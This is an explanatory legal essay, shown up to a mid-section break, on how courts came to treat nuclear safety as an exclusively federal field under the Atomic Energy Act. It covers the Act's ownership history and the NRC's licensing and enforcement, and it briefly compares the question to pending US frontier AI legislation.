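# How the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made nuclear safety an exclusively federal field, and how US frontier AI bills compare

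## Field preemption and the Atomic Energy Act in outline

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the main US statute on civilian nuclear energy. It allows private companies to build and run nuclear power plants, and to handle their fuel, if they hold licenses from a federal commission, which was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since. Courts have long held that the Act gives the federal government exclusive authority over radiological safety, which means protecting people and the environment against radiation from nuclear materials and facilities. A state may decide that it does not need another power station or that nuclear electricity costs too much, but it may not set its own limits on the radioactivity a reactor releases unless Congress has given it that power.

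The Act has no general clause making nuclear safety an exclusively federal field. The Eighth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to decide whether states were excluded, in *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971). It found no provision giving the federal government sole authority over radiation from power plants, but still ruled against the state. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983), the Supreme Court held that federal law occupies "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers that Congress had expressly ceded to the states. In the lead opinion of the Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), three justices also noted that the Act has no provision expressly displacing state law.

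The gap was deliberate. At 1959 hearings on an amendment about the states, the lawyer for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the bill should declare reactors an exclusively federal matter. Robert Lowenstein of the AEC's legal office answered that the agency had considered such a clause and decided against it, because nobody could define in advance where exclusive federal authority began and ended. Lowenstein thought the bill made the point clear "without saying in so many words" and that the courts could settle the details. Representative Durham objected that a law should be clear enough to avoid litigation. His concern proved justified when a federal district court struck down California's moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1979 and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983.

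The same question could soon arise for artificial intelligence. California and New York have transparency laws for the most powerful AI models, and the Illinois legislature passed a bill in 2026, as IAPP's *A view from DC* reported. Bills in Congress, such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create federal oversight of the companies that build these models. That bill would expressly displace some state laws, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. But such a clause does not stop a court from finding that the law also displaces others by implication, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Federal Preemption* (2019).

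### Three kinds of preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Courts recognize three kinds of preemption.

In express preemption, Congress writes into the statute which state laws give way. Jason Heflin (2023), in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, gives the unusually broad example of the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, which supersedes all state laws that "relate to" a covered benefit plan. The Atomic Energy Act has no express clause that broad, but it does have a narrow one about guns. Section 161A, a later addition codified as *Use of firearms by security personnel* (2018), allows the NRC to authorize weapons for guards at nuclear sites notwithstanding "any law (including regulations) of a State". The NRC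 calls this preemption in the title of its rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Authorization for use of enhanced weapons and preemption of firearms laws*. So a state ban on a type of rifle does not bind a guard whom the NRC has authorized to carry one.

Conflict preemption needs no such clause. It arises when nobody could obey both laws at once, as would happen if a federal license required a plant to keep a tank sealed and a state order required the plant to vent it. It also arises when obeying both is possible but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court gave a nuclear example of this second kind in 1983, when it said that a state's judgment that nuclear power was too unsafe to develop further would conflict with the NRC's finding that construction could go ahead while the problem of nuclear waste remained unsolved.

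Field preemption reaches further. When Congress has reserved a whole subject, called the occupied field, to federal regulation, state rules on that subject are invalid even if they are compatible with the federal ones. Once a court finds an occupied field, it asks only whether the federal statute in any way regulates the matter on which the state wants to act.

The Minnesota case shows how much difference this makes. Northern States Power, an electric utility, was building a nuclear plant at Monticello. In May 1969 the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency granted it a waste disposal permit on condition that it monitor its radioactive discharges and keep them within limits substantially stricter than the AEC's. The company sued that August. Everyone agreed that it was complying with the federal rules and that it could meet both sets of limits by meeting the stricter one. Minnesota was pursuing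 the same goal as the AEC, with more caution, but it still lost. The Eighth Circuit held that only the federal government could regulate the construction and operation of nuclear plants, including what they discharge. The Supreme Court affirmed in 1972 without an opinion.

Field and conflict preemption overlap more than these definitions suggest. The Eighth Circuit also reasoned that states, if allowed to be stricter, might be so overprotective that they stunted an industry Congress wanted to encourage, which is an argument from conflict. The Supreme Court has cautioned that the categories are not rigidly distinct, as Heflin notes. The distinction still makes a large practical difference to a state legislature, which can often draft a law to avoid a conflict but can avoid an occupied field only by regulating something else.

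### How courts infer a field

If Congress has not declared a field closed, a court has to infer that it is closed from the laws Congress enacted. Heflin describes all preemption as a question of what Congress intended, and field preemption as perhaps the hardest kind to apply, because even a court that is sure a field exists must still determine its limits.

In 1983 the Supreme Court restated the usual grounds for inferring field preemption. Federal regulation may be so pervasive that Congress can reasonably be taken to have left the states no room to add to it. The federal interest in the subject may be dominant. Or the purpose of the federal law and the character of the duties it creates may imply the same intent to exclude the states. The Eighth Circuit had used a similar list, adding legislative history and the need for national uniformity. It also considered the regulations the agency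 went on to write.

Most of these grounds depend on how a statute works: who may own the regulated thing, which activities need permission, whether the agency can refuse it, whether anyone inspects, and what Congress expressly left to the states or allowed them to take over. A court has little other evidence to go on. These features also determine the scope of the field. The AEC never had authority over whether a region needed more electricity or what customers should pay for it, so the Supreme Court concluded that Congress had left those questions to the states.

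But when Congress legislates on a subject that states have traditionally governed, courts assume that state powers survive unless Congress clearly meant to remove them. Judge Van Oosterhout relied on this assumption in dissenting from the Minnesota decision. The judge argued that protecting residents from pollution is a classic state function, and that the Act made the AEC responsible for radiation from reactors but never made that responsibility exclusive. The judge also reasoned that Congress knew how to write an express preemption clause and had declined to do so.

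This objection is serious, and pervasive regulation alone does not answer it. A long and detailed federal rulebook is good evidence that Congress wanted thorough federal regulation, but weaker evidence that it wanted nobody else to regulate, since the rulebook could serve as a national minimum on which states might build. A court needs further evidence to conclude that federal authority is exclusive. The Eighth Circuit found it mainly in the 1959 amendment, which let states take over defined parts of radiation control by agreement with the AEC. The majority reasoned that such agreements would have been pointless if the states already held the power.

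Judges also differ over what counts as evidence that Congress meant to preempt state law. The majority in the Minnesota case relied on a 1959 committee report that described the AEC's authority over radiation hazards as exclusive, and gave weight to the AEC's own reading of the Act. Under the much stricter approach of the lead opinion in *Virginia Uranium*, a court should look for any purpose to preempt in the statute's text and structure. Only three of the nine justices signed that opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. If courts adopt its method, though, they will give less weight to committee reports and remarks at hearings and more to the operative provisions.

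### What the Act covers

Federal authority under the Act covers three classes of material and two classes of facility. All five are technical terms defined in the section of the U.S. Code headed *Definitions*.

*Special nuclear material*, which is used in reactor fuel and bombs, means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any other material that the Commission determines should be included. Isotopes are variants of an element that differ in atomic weight, and these two split readily. *Source material* is the raw input, which means uranium, thorium, and ores containing them above a concentration that the Commission sets by regulation. The Commission may add other materials to this category too.

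*Byproduct material* is the untidy class. At its core is anything made radioactive in the course of producing or using special nuclear material, which takes in many of the radioisotopes that hospitals and factories use. Congress has since widened the class several times:

- In 1978 it added the tailings, or leftover wastes, from processing uranium and thorium ore.
- In 2005 it added radium-226 sources and material made radioactive in particle accelerators, where these serve commercial, medical or research purposes. It also let the Commission add other natural sources that pose a similar threat.
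- In 2024 it made clear that material made radioactive in fusion machines counts too.

The Act has never covered all radiation, and its reach has shifted when Congress changed the wording. In 1959 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy grouped radium with X-ray machines, as a source of radiation that the states already regulated. Nearly half a century later, Congress brought radium under the Act by amending a definition.

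The Act defines a *production facility* as equipment that can make special nuclear material, and a *utilization facility* as equipment that can use it or that is specially suited to using atomic energy. A power reactor such as Monticello is a utilization facility. The Commission decides by rule which equipment qualifies as either type, based on whether the quantity made or used matters to national defense and security or the manner of operation affects public health and safety. Important components designed for such equipment also count. Atomic weapons are excluded from the definition of a utilization facility, and uranium enrichment equipment does not count as a production facility for most licensing purposes.

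These definitions give the Commission considerable control over the scope of its own authority. It can add a new fuel to the list of special nuclear materials, or bring a new kind of machine within the facility definitions, without new legislation.

### The Act from 1946 to 1974

The statute took its basic shape in five steps.

- **1946:** The first Atomic Energy Act created the AEC and made it, as agent of the United States, the owner of all fissionable material and of the plants that produced it.
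- **1954:** Congress rewrote the Act so that private companies could own and operate reactors under AEC licenses, while special nuclear material stayed in government ownership and companies leased it.
- **1959:** Congress added section 274, under which the AEC could hand defined parts of radiation control to a state by agreement with its governor, but had to keep authority over reactors.
- **1964:** Congress allowed private ownership of special nuclear material, and provided that the change took nothing away from the AEC's existing power to regulate it.
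- **1974:** Congress abolished the AEC and split its work, giving licensing and safety regulation to the new NRC, which began operating in 1975, and the rest to a separate energy research agency.

The Act still defines "Commission" as the Atomic Energy Commission, but for licensing and safety regulation the term now means the NRC.

The federal monopoly that preceded the 1954 Act helped the federal side in court. In 1946 there was no private nuclear industry for states to regulate, because the government owned the plants and the material. The Eighth Circuit read the 1954 Act as giving up part of that monopoly to companies that accepted federal safety controls, and it found no similar transfer of safety powers to the states. This reasoning assumes that states needed a grant of authority from Congress. Courts ordinarily presume the opposite, that states keep their powers over health and safety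 until Congress takes them away. The Supreme Court acknowledged that presumption in 1983 but weighed it against the years of federal monopoly. It is therefore unclear how much the inference that Congress occupied the field depends on that monopoly, which matters for any industry the government has never owned.

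## Federal ownership of nuclear material and its end in 1964

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC the owner of all "fissionable material", the older term for special nuclear material. Anyone who already held some lost title to it and received compensation. The AEC also became the only lawful owner of plants that could produce it, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The monopoly did not extend to source material. A company could own uranium, and it needed a license to buy, sell or export it only after it had left the ground.

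Yates (1976) argued in *Preemption under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* that this was still enough for a complete monopoly, because the AEC controlled the supply of fissionable material and nobody could produce nuclear fission without it. This is slightly too simple, because a reactor can run on unenriched uranium. But such a reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so the ban on private production would have applied to it anyway.

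In these early years, ownership was also a way to enforce safety. The AEC could lend material to researchers, hospitals and licensed users in amounts too small for a weapon. It had to refuse anyone not equipped to follow its safety standards and recall material from anyone who broke them.

### Private reactors and federal fuel

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors and even production plants if the AEC licensed them. But section 52 made all special nuclear material in the country the property of the United States, including any that private companies might later produce. Congress justified this by finding that federal ownership was essential to "the common defense and security". The rule bound states as well as companies, because the Act's definition of a "person" includes a state, so a state that wanted to run its own reactor would have had to borrow the fuel.

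In 1960, a utility that ran its own nuclear power station owned the reactor, but the United States owned the enriched uranium inside it. The utility leased the uranium and had no rights in it beyond those defined in its fuel license. It also held a license for the reactor from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which treated the station as a research and development project. In its annual report for 1964, the AEC (1965) explained that it licensed every power reactor on that basis because it had not yet found any type to be of practical commercial value.

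The utility paid to use the uranium. The Act allowed the AEC to charge research licensees and required it to charge commercial ones, who would also have had to pay for whatever their reactors consumed. In January 1963 the annual charge was 4.75 percent of the uranium's value, so a company holding $10 million worth of fuel would have paid $475,000 a year.

Meanwhile the reactor was turning some of the uranium the utility rented into plutonium. Under section 52, that plutonium belonged to the United States from the moment it formed, even inside a private company's reactor. The government had to pay the utility a "fair price" for producing it. The AEC based the price on what the plutonium was worth for the government's own purposes, could give some weight to the cost of production, and could guarantee the price for up to seven years.

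Commonwealth Edison (1965), the utility that ran the Dresden reactor in Illinois, estimated in a letter to the AEC that two batches of used fuel due back in the second half of 1966 would contain about 41 metric tons of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium. The utility and the AEC had reached a provisional financial settlement on the first batch in 1963, but the fuel did not start moving to the reprocessing plant until 1965.

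Every fuel license was subject to the government's right of recapture, which the Act reserved in its section on war and national emergency. In using that right, the government would have been recovering its own property. To requisition a privately owned production plant, it had to pay just compensation.

### The 1964 Act

In March 1963, the AEC sent Congress a draft bill to end compulsory federal ownership. Industry representatives testified in favor, and the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act became law on August 26, 1964. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the ownership requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and said the government would keep the necessary control over the material.

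Much of the case for ending federal ownership was financial. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) calculated that, if nothing changed, the government might have three or four billion dollars tied up in fuel for power reactors by 1980. Making utilities buy their fuel would shift that expense to them. The AEC expected this to add 0.2 to 0.4 mills (a mill is a tenth of a cent) to the cost of a kilowatt-hour at most reactors, but expected competition and a new enrichment service to offset the increase during the 1970s. Neither the AEC nor President Johnson presented the change as a loosening of safety regulation.

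The U.S. Congress (1964) repealed section 52 and extinguished any title that the United States held solely because of it. Material that the government held through some other lawful transaction stayed federal, so the existing leases did not turn into gifts. The changeover took almost nine years:

- **August 26, 1964:** Private companies could own special nuclear material if they held a license.
- **January 1, 1969:** The AEC could begin enriching privately owned uranium for a fee, in plants that it continued to own.
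- **December 31, 1970:** This was the last day on which the AEC could lease new fuel to power reactor operators. Its duty to buy their plutonium at guaranteed prices covered deliveries up to the same date.
- **June 30, 1973:** Existing leases to those operators ended, and they had to buy the fuel or return it.

The two leasing deadlines applied to power reactors. A research laboratory could go on leasing.

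Congress also had to reword the part of the 1954 Act that depended on federal ownership. The Act had prohibited unauthorized possession of special nuclear material "which is the property of the United States", which would not have covered material owned by private companies. Congress replaced this with a rule that nobody could own, possess or transfer the material without a license. It also directed the AEC to refuse a license that would create an unreasonable risk to public health and safety, whereas the corresponding 1954 provision had mentioned only defense and security. The Act's statement of purpose now called for government control of the material "whether owned by the Government or others".

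### Owner and regulator

Before 1964, the AEC controlled nuclear fuel as both its owner and its regulator. As the owner, it could set a charge for leased fuel, attach conditions and decide who got the material, but this gave it power only over people who had its property. Its power as a regulator came from statute and extended to everyone the statute covered, whoever owned the material. One condition of the fuel license reserved title to the United States, and another required users to meet the AEC's safety standards. In 1964, Congress deleted the condition about title and kept the one about safety.

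Ownership does not normally shut out other regulators, which matters for preemption. A haulage company driving a leased truck must still obey the state's speed limit, whatever its lease says. The Constitution does protect federal property in ways that it does not protect a leasing firm's trucks, and a state could hardly have confiscated the AEC's uranium. But limiting what a private utility discharges into a river is quite different from confiscating federal property.

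Federal ownership had even less bearing on Minnesota's case, because the state was regulating radioactive waste discharges, which consist largely of byproduct material, not special nuclear material. As Yates noted, private companies could own byproduct material from 1954. Even if Congress had never repealed section 52, federal title would not have covered most of what Minnesota was trying to limit.

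Yates traced the Act's constitutional support to Congress's powers to regulate interstate commerce, provide for the common defense, and make rules for federal property. Ending compulsory federal ownership of nuclear material weakened only the third basis for the Act.

### Whether ownership made safety a federal field

The original text of the 1954 Act gives some support to the simplest version of the ownership claim, that nuclear safety became exclusively federal because the fuel was federal property. In one of the Act's findings, Congress reasoned that when the United States lets others use its property, it must regulate that use to protect public health and safety. But in other findings on the same list, Congress called for federal regulation of nuclear materials and reactors without mentioning who owned them. In 1964 Congress deleted the finding about the use of federal property, along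 with the one about title, and kept the rest.

A bigger problem is that Minnesota issued its disputed permit in May 1969, almost five years after the repeal of section 52, and the Eighth Circuit ruled in 1971. The case is an imperfect test, because utilities could still lease fuel from the government at the time and many probably did. But the law no longer required federal ownership, and the ruling did not depend on it. Environmental Law Reporter's *Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act* (1979) traced the decision to two subsections of the 1959 amendment, neither of which concerns ownership of the fuel. One reserves certain matters to the AEC, and the other preserves state regulation for purposes other than protection against radiation.

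The 1983 decision shows more clearly that neither ruling depended on federal ownership of nuclear material. The leases to power reactor operators had ended nearly ten years earlier, and the Supreme Court still held that the federal government occupied the field of nuclear safety.

Federal ownership was not sufficient to make safety regulation exclusively federal either. When Congress passed the 1959 amendment, the federal government still owned all special nuclear material in the country. The amendment nonetheless allowed the AEC to transfer to states the regulation of quantities too small to sustain a chain reaction. Congress evidently saw no difficulty in a state regulating the safety of a material that the United States owned.

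A better argument for the importance of ownership is that, because of the federal monopoly, no state programs for inspecting reactors existed when private industry began. If private companies had been building reactors since 1946 and the states had been inspecting them, a court reading the 1954 Act would have had to ask whether Congress clearly meant to abolish working state programs. Yates reports the suggestion that states therefore have no historic police power (the general authority to protect health and safety) over atomic energy. If that is right, the usual presumption in favor of state law has much less force here.

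Courts, including the Eighth Circuit, relied on this history. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court said the government had relaxed its monopoly over fissionable materials and nuclear technology and put a complex federal scheme in its place. Yates presents the change as an exchange of government ownership and direct control for pervasive licensing to guard against radiation. On this account, responsibility for safety passed directly from a federal owner to a federal licensing agency, with no interval in which the states might have acquired it.

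This argument persuasively explains why judges found exclusive federal authority natural, but it has two weaknesses as an account of what Congress intended. First, it depends on how a court describes the subject being regulated. States had no record of regulating nuclear fission, but they had regulated radiation. As Yates pointed out, the 1946 Act left them their traditional authority over X-ray machines, particle accelerators and most naturally radioactive materials. If the subject is pollution, as the dissenting judge in the Minnesota case thought, the states had been regulating it all along.

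The other weakness is that the lack of a tradition of state regulation only removes an obstacle to preemption, and a court still needs evidence that Congress excluded the states. A court can learn very little about what Congress wanted for a private nuclear industry from the eight years when states had none to regulate. Congress's decision to replace ownership with licensing is better evidence, because it suggests that Congress wanted federal control of safety to continue. Whether Congress wanted that control to be exclusive depends on the licensing provisions and the terms it set for the states.

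The historical argument also does not apply to frontier AI, which has never been a federal monopoly and will not become one unless the government nationalizes it.

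## Licensing, inspection and enforcement under the Act

The licensing system that remained after federal ownership ended is based on a ban. Section 101 of the Act makes it unlawful for anyone in the United States to make, acquire, possess, use, import or export a reactor "except under and in accordance with a license issued by the Commission". Other sections impose similar bans on nuclear materials. A company that acts without a required license breaks the law even if nobody is harmed.

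The Act's own section numbers differ from those of the U.S. Code, where the Act begins at 42 U.S.C. 2011 and section 101 becomes section 2131. In the Act as the U.S. Congress had amended it by July 2024, these are the main activities that need a license:

| Subject | What needs a license | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| Special nuclear material | Owning, possessing, acquiring, transferring, importing or exporting it | 53, 57 |
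| Source material | Transferring, receiving, importing or exporting it once it has left the ground | 62, 63 |
| Byproduct material | Making, owning, possessing, acquiring, transferring, importing or exporting it | 81 |
| Production and utilization facilities, including reactors | Making, acquiring, possessing, using, transferring, importing or exporting them | 101, 103, 104 |

Section 107 also requires the NRC to set qualifications for individual reactor operators, license them and suspend their licenses for violations when it thinks suspension desirable. A power company needs permission for its reactor, its fuel and the radioactive material the reactor makes, but section 161 h. allows the NRC to combine several permissions in one document.

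Section 101 is broader than it looks. Congress added the word "use" in 1956, according to the amendment history in the United States Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015). This removed any argument that a company could run a reactor without "possessing" it. The phrase "in accordance with" means a licensed company violates section 101 itself if it breaks the terms of its license.

Some people can handle nuclear material without applying for a license. The NRC may exempt small quantities or particular uses of special nuclear material if it finds that the exemption would not harm national defense or create an unreasonable risk to public health. It can also issue a general license, a standing permission for everyone who meets its terms. Smoke detectors often contain a little americium, a byproduct material, but the NRC has exempted their owners from needing a license. The ban still applies wherever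 the NRC has not lifted it.

### What an applicant must prove

Section 103, which governs commercial reactors, sets three conditions for a license. The project must serve a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it will use. The applicant must be equipped to follow the NRC's safety standards and must agree to follow them. The applicant must also agree to give the NRC whatever technical information the agency needs to protect the public and national defense.

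An applicant who meets these conditions has a strong claim to a license, because section 103 b. provides that the Commission "shall issue" it. The NRC cannot turn down a qualified company simply because the agency dislikes nuclear power. But under section 103 d. it must refuse any license that, in its opinion, would be "inimical" to national defense or to public health and safety. Sections 57 and 69 contain similar bars for special nuclear material and source material.

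Section 182 requires a license applicant to provide the information the NRC specifies about its technical and financial qualifications, character and citizenship. An applicant to operate a reactor must also describe the plant, its location, and the amount, kind and source of its fuel, in enough detail for the NRC to find that operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". These technical specifications become part of the license. The applicant must swear to or affirm the application, and the NRC can demand more information until the license expires.

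The Act's central safety standard is "adequate protection," which it does not define. Congress left the NRC to work out what the standard requires, through general rules and individual decisions. This gives the agency a great deal of discretion, but it also means the agency must reach a conclusion about safety, not just check that the forms are complete.

Section 104 directs the NRC to regulate reactors for medical treatment and research as lightly as its duties allow. The operator of a research reactor may sell some of what the reactor produces, but no more than 75 percent of the reactor's annual costs may go toward commercial sales and no more than 50 percent toward selling energy.

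Until 1970, the AEC also licensed power reactors under section 104, as research projects. According to the United States Code, Congress then let the AEC issue commercial licenses without first finding practical value, and moved new commercial reactors to section 103. Reactors whose construction the AEC had already licensed under section 104 b. stayed under that section, including Monticello, the plant in the Minnesota case. Section 104 b. calls for the minimum regulation needed to meet the agency's obligations, but the NRC must still refuse a license that would endanger the public.

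### Hearings

Under section 189, when the NRC grants, suspends, revokes or amends a license, it must hold a hearing if anyone "whose interest may be affected" asks for one, and must admit that person as a party. A neighbor worried about a reactor can request a hearing, and so can a company about to lose its license. A state government can also take part as a party, but the NRC makes the decision.

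Section 189 requires the NRC to hold a hearing before it grants a permit to build a power reactor, even if nobody objects. The NRC can later issue an operating license without a hearing if it gives 30 days' notice and no affected person requests one.

Section 191 lets the commissioners appoint an atomic safety and licensing board to conduct these hearings in their place, with one member experienced in administrative proceedings and two with technical or other relevant qualifications. The board can take evidence and decide the case if the Commission has authorized it to. Anyone who loses can challenge the final order in a federal appeals court.

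### One reactor from application to decommissioning

To build a reactor under the older, two-step procedure in the NRC's rules (10 CFR Part 50), a utility first applies for a construction permit. Under section 182 c. of the Act, the NRC must notify the agency that regulates the utility's electricity rates and advertise the application in the Federal Register once a week for four weeks. The NRC cannot issue a commercial power license until four weeks after the last notice.

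The application also goes to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in the Act. Section 182 b. requires the committee to write a report on the application, which the NRC must normally make public. NRC staff also do their own technical and environmental reviews. The NRC can then refuse the permit, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as a stronger containment building or a different cooling system.

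A construction permit states the earliest and latest dates for finishing the plant. If the utility misses the latest date, it loses the permit unless the NRC finds good cause to extend the date. For most purposes the Act treats a construction permit as a license, so the NRC can revoke it or order changes during construction. The NRC can therefore stop work over a serious defect in the concrete or welding years before the plant has any fuel.

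Once the reactor is complete, the utility still needs an operating license. Under section 185 a., the NRC must first find that the plant matches the application and will operate in accordance with the Act and the NRC's rules. If the NRC finds this and nobody has shown good cause to refuse, it must issue the license.

Under the two-step procedure, a utility may spend billions of dollars before it learns whether it can operate the reactor. In 1992 Congress added an alternative to the Act, the combined license, which authorizes both construction and operation. Under the detailed rules in Part 52, the NRC makes its main safety decision before construction begins. The license lists the inspections, tests and analyses the utility must carry out and the results it must achieve.

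Before a utility with a combined license can start its reactor, section 185 b. requires the NRC to find that the plant has met all the acceptance criteria. The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before the utility plans to load fuel, and affected people then have 60 days to ask for a hearing. They must present initial evidence that the plant has failed or will fail one of the criteria, and explain what that would mean for safety. The NRC can let the reactor operate while a hearing is pending if it finds reasonable assurance that the public will have adequate protection.

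Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia followed this route. The NRC issued its combined license in February 2012 and found in August 2022 that the finished plant met the acceptance criteria, which allowed the reactor to start. The unit entered service in July 2023, and Heflin describes it as the first newly constructed reactor in the country since 1996.

**Operation and amendment.** A reactor's technical specifications are binding while it is running. If the utility wants to change them, perhaps to run the reactor at higher power, it must ask the NRC to amend the license. The NRC can reject the request, limit the change or approve it. Section 189 allows an amendment to take effect at once, even if a hearing request is pending, if the NRC determines that the amendment raises "no significant hazards consideration". The NRC must consult the state where the plant is located before making that determination,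 but it does not need the state's agreement.

The NRC can also change the license against the utility's wishes. Section 183 d. subjects every license to the provisions of the Act "now or hereafter in effect" and to all valid NRC rules, and section 187 allows later statutes and rules to alter its terms, so a utility cannot count on safety requirements staying the same for 40 years. Section 184 requires the NRC's written consent before the utility sells the plant or another company takes control of the license indirectly, for instance by buying the utility.

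Section 103 limits a commercial license to 40 years. Since 2005, that period has started when the NRC authorizes operation. The NRC may renew the license, and under Part 54 of its rules it has granted renewals of up to 20 years at a time, after reviewing how the utility will manage the plant's aging. It can also refuse renewal or make it conditional on further inspections and repairs.

**Decommissioning.** A utility can decide to close its reactor, but it still needs a license to possess the used fuel and other radioactive material on the site. Section 161 i. lets the NRC make sure that there will be enough money to dismantle the plant, and extends this power to former licensees who still control a decommissioning fund. The NRC's rules have generally given utilities up to 60 years to finish the work. Before ending the license, the NRC checks whether the site meets its radiation limits, and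 can require more cleanup if the site exceeds them.

Some of these details may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A revised rule could reorganize the stages, but it could not remove requirements that Congress wrote into the Act.

### Standards and inspection

Most of the detailed safety requirements come from NRC rules, not from the Act. Section 161 b. authorizes the Commission to set standards for possessing and using all three classes of nuclear material. Section 161 i. allows it to regulate the design, location and operation of nuclear facilities "in order to protect health and to minimize danger to life or property". These powers let the NRC decide how thick a wall must be, how many pumps a plant needs and how much radioactivity it may release. Minnesota's dispute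 with Northern States Power was about limits on radioactive releases.

Section 161 o. lets the NRC check compliance by demanding reports, requiring companies to keep records and arranging inspections. Section 161 c. also lets it take sworn testimony and subpoena witnesses and documents. If someone ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order them to comply and punish them for contempt if they still refuse.

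The Act does not specify how often most inspections should happen or who should carry them out. The NRC mainly relies on its own staff, known as resident inspectors, whom it stations at operating power plants. They work at the site every day, watching the control room, following maintenance work and looking into problems as they arise. They can learn about a failed pump on the morning it fails, without waiting for the utility's report. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine particular subjects, such as fire protection or radiation safety.

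Section 170D of the Act requires the NRC to evaluate security at least once every three years at the classes of facility it selects. The evaluations include exercises in which a mock attacking force tests the facility's guards. The NRC must make sure the licensee corrects any serious weakness that an exercise reveals.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Congress also tried to make sure the NRC learned of emergencies sooner. A 1980 law, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required the agency to set up "instantaneous and uninterrupted verbal communication" with every licensed power reactor. The law requires reactor licenses to include a condition that the operator notify the NRC immediately of any accident that could release more radioactive fission products than the NRC allows in normal operation. An operator that fails to do so can lose its license.

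Under Section 190, nobody can use a required incident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the incident, which gives companies a reason to report frankly. Section 235 protects inspectors by extending to them the federal penalties for killing or assaulting government officers.

### Fines, prosecutions and shutdowns

Section 234 allows the NRC to impose civil penalties for violations of licenses, rules and orders. The statute sets the maximum at $100,000 per violation, but the agency adjusts it for inflation. The current maximum is $372,240 per violation per day, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price figures needed for the calculation.

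Under the daily rule, which also appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a single violation that continues for thirty days could cost a company up to $11,167,200. Before imposing a penalty, the NRC must send a written notice that identifies the violation and the proposed penalty. The company can reply in writing, and the NRC may reduce or cancel the penalty. If the company does not pay, the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

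The Justice Department handles criminal cases under the Act. The Federal Bureau of Investigation investigates suspected crimes, and only the Attorney General can bring a prosecution. Under section 222, a person who willfully violates the bans in section 57 or 101 faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000, though general federal sentencing law now allows larger fines. If the person meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country, the sentence can be life imprisonment.

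Section 223 b. applies to individual directors, officers and employees of companies that build reactors or supply their parts. They commit a crime if they knowingly and willfully break the rules in a way that seriously impairs an essential safety component, or could have if nobody had noticed. A first conviction carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $25,000 for each day of the violation.

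If the NRC believes that someone is about to break the Act or one of its rules, section 232 lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction.

The NRC can also revoke a license under Section 186 for a material false statement in the application, for failure to build or operate the plant as the license requires, or for violations of the Act or NRC rules. It can also revoke a license because of conditions that would have justified refusing it, even if the company did nothing wrong. For example, if an inspection reveals a dangerous, previously unknown fault under the site, the NRC can reconsider whether a reactor should be there.

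General federal administrative law usually requires the NRC to give notice and a chance to correct the problem before it revokes a license. But in cases of extreme importance to national defense or public health, section 186 c. lets the NRC recover the nuclear material or enter and operate the plant before following those procedures. After revocation, section 188 lets the NRC take over and run a plant if the public needs the electricity. It must consult the state or federal agency that regulates the utility and pay just compensation. If Congress declares war or a national emergency, section 108 gives the NRC further powers, including the power to suspend any license and order a reactor to operate.

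The Davis-Besse case in Ohio gives a better idea than these takeover powers of how the NRC deals with a serious failure in practice. In March 2002, workers at the plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. The previous autumn, NRC staff had drafted an order that would have required the operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001. They then accepted the company's proposal to keep running until mid-February.

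The company had given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections. The reactor stayed shut for two years, until the NRC approved its restart in March 2004. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million, then the largest in its history. In January 2006 the subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to settle the criminal case.

The NRC did not revoke the license, although false statements and safety violations are both grounds for revocation. Two years without electricity from the plant probably punished the company more than the NRC's fine did. The case also shows the limits of strong legal powers. The NRC could have ordered an earlier shutdown, and it had inspectors at the plant, but it relied on bad information and chose to wait.

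### Four properties of the licensing system

Courts later relied on this system when they inferred that Congress had reserved nuclear safety to the federal government. The term "licensing" is imprecise because the Act's system combines four properties, and Congress could adopt any of them without the others.

The first is the breadth of the activities covered. The Act covers fuel, waste, reactors, reactor parts and the people who operate them, from the making of a component to the final cleanup. If it had required a license only to sell nuclear electricity, a company could have built and tested a reactor without one. The coverage has gaps, since the bans on source material do not apply until it leaves the ground. Breadth does not depend on how strong the regulation is, since Congress could have required every nuclear company to file an annual report without giving the AEC power to stop any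 of them.

A few weaker duties in the Act require people to give the government information but do not by themselves require anyone to obtain permission. Under section 151 c., anyone who makes an invention useful for producing or using atomic energy must report it to the Commission within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it. The inventor does not have to wait for an answer. Section 65 lets the NRC demand reports from people who handle source material.

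The second property is that the Act requires permission in advance. A utility cannot legally start building a reactor without a permit, so the burden of delay falls on the utility, which must wait while the NRC decides. Under a system that relied on fines and lawsuits after an accident, companies could proceed until somebody proved that they had broken a rule.

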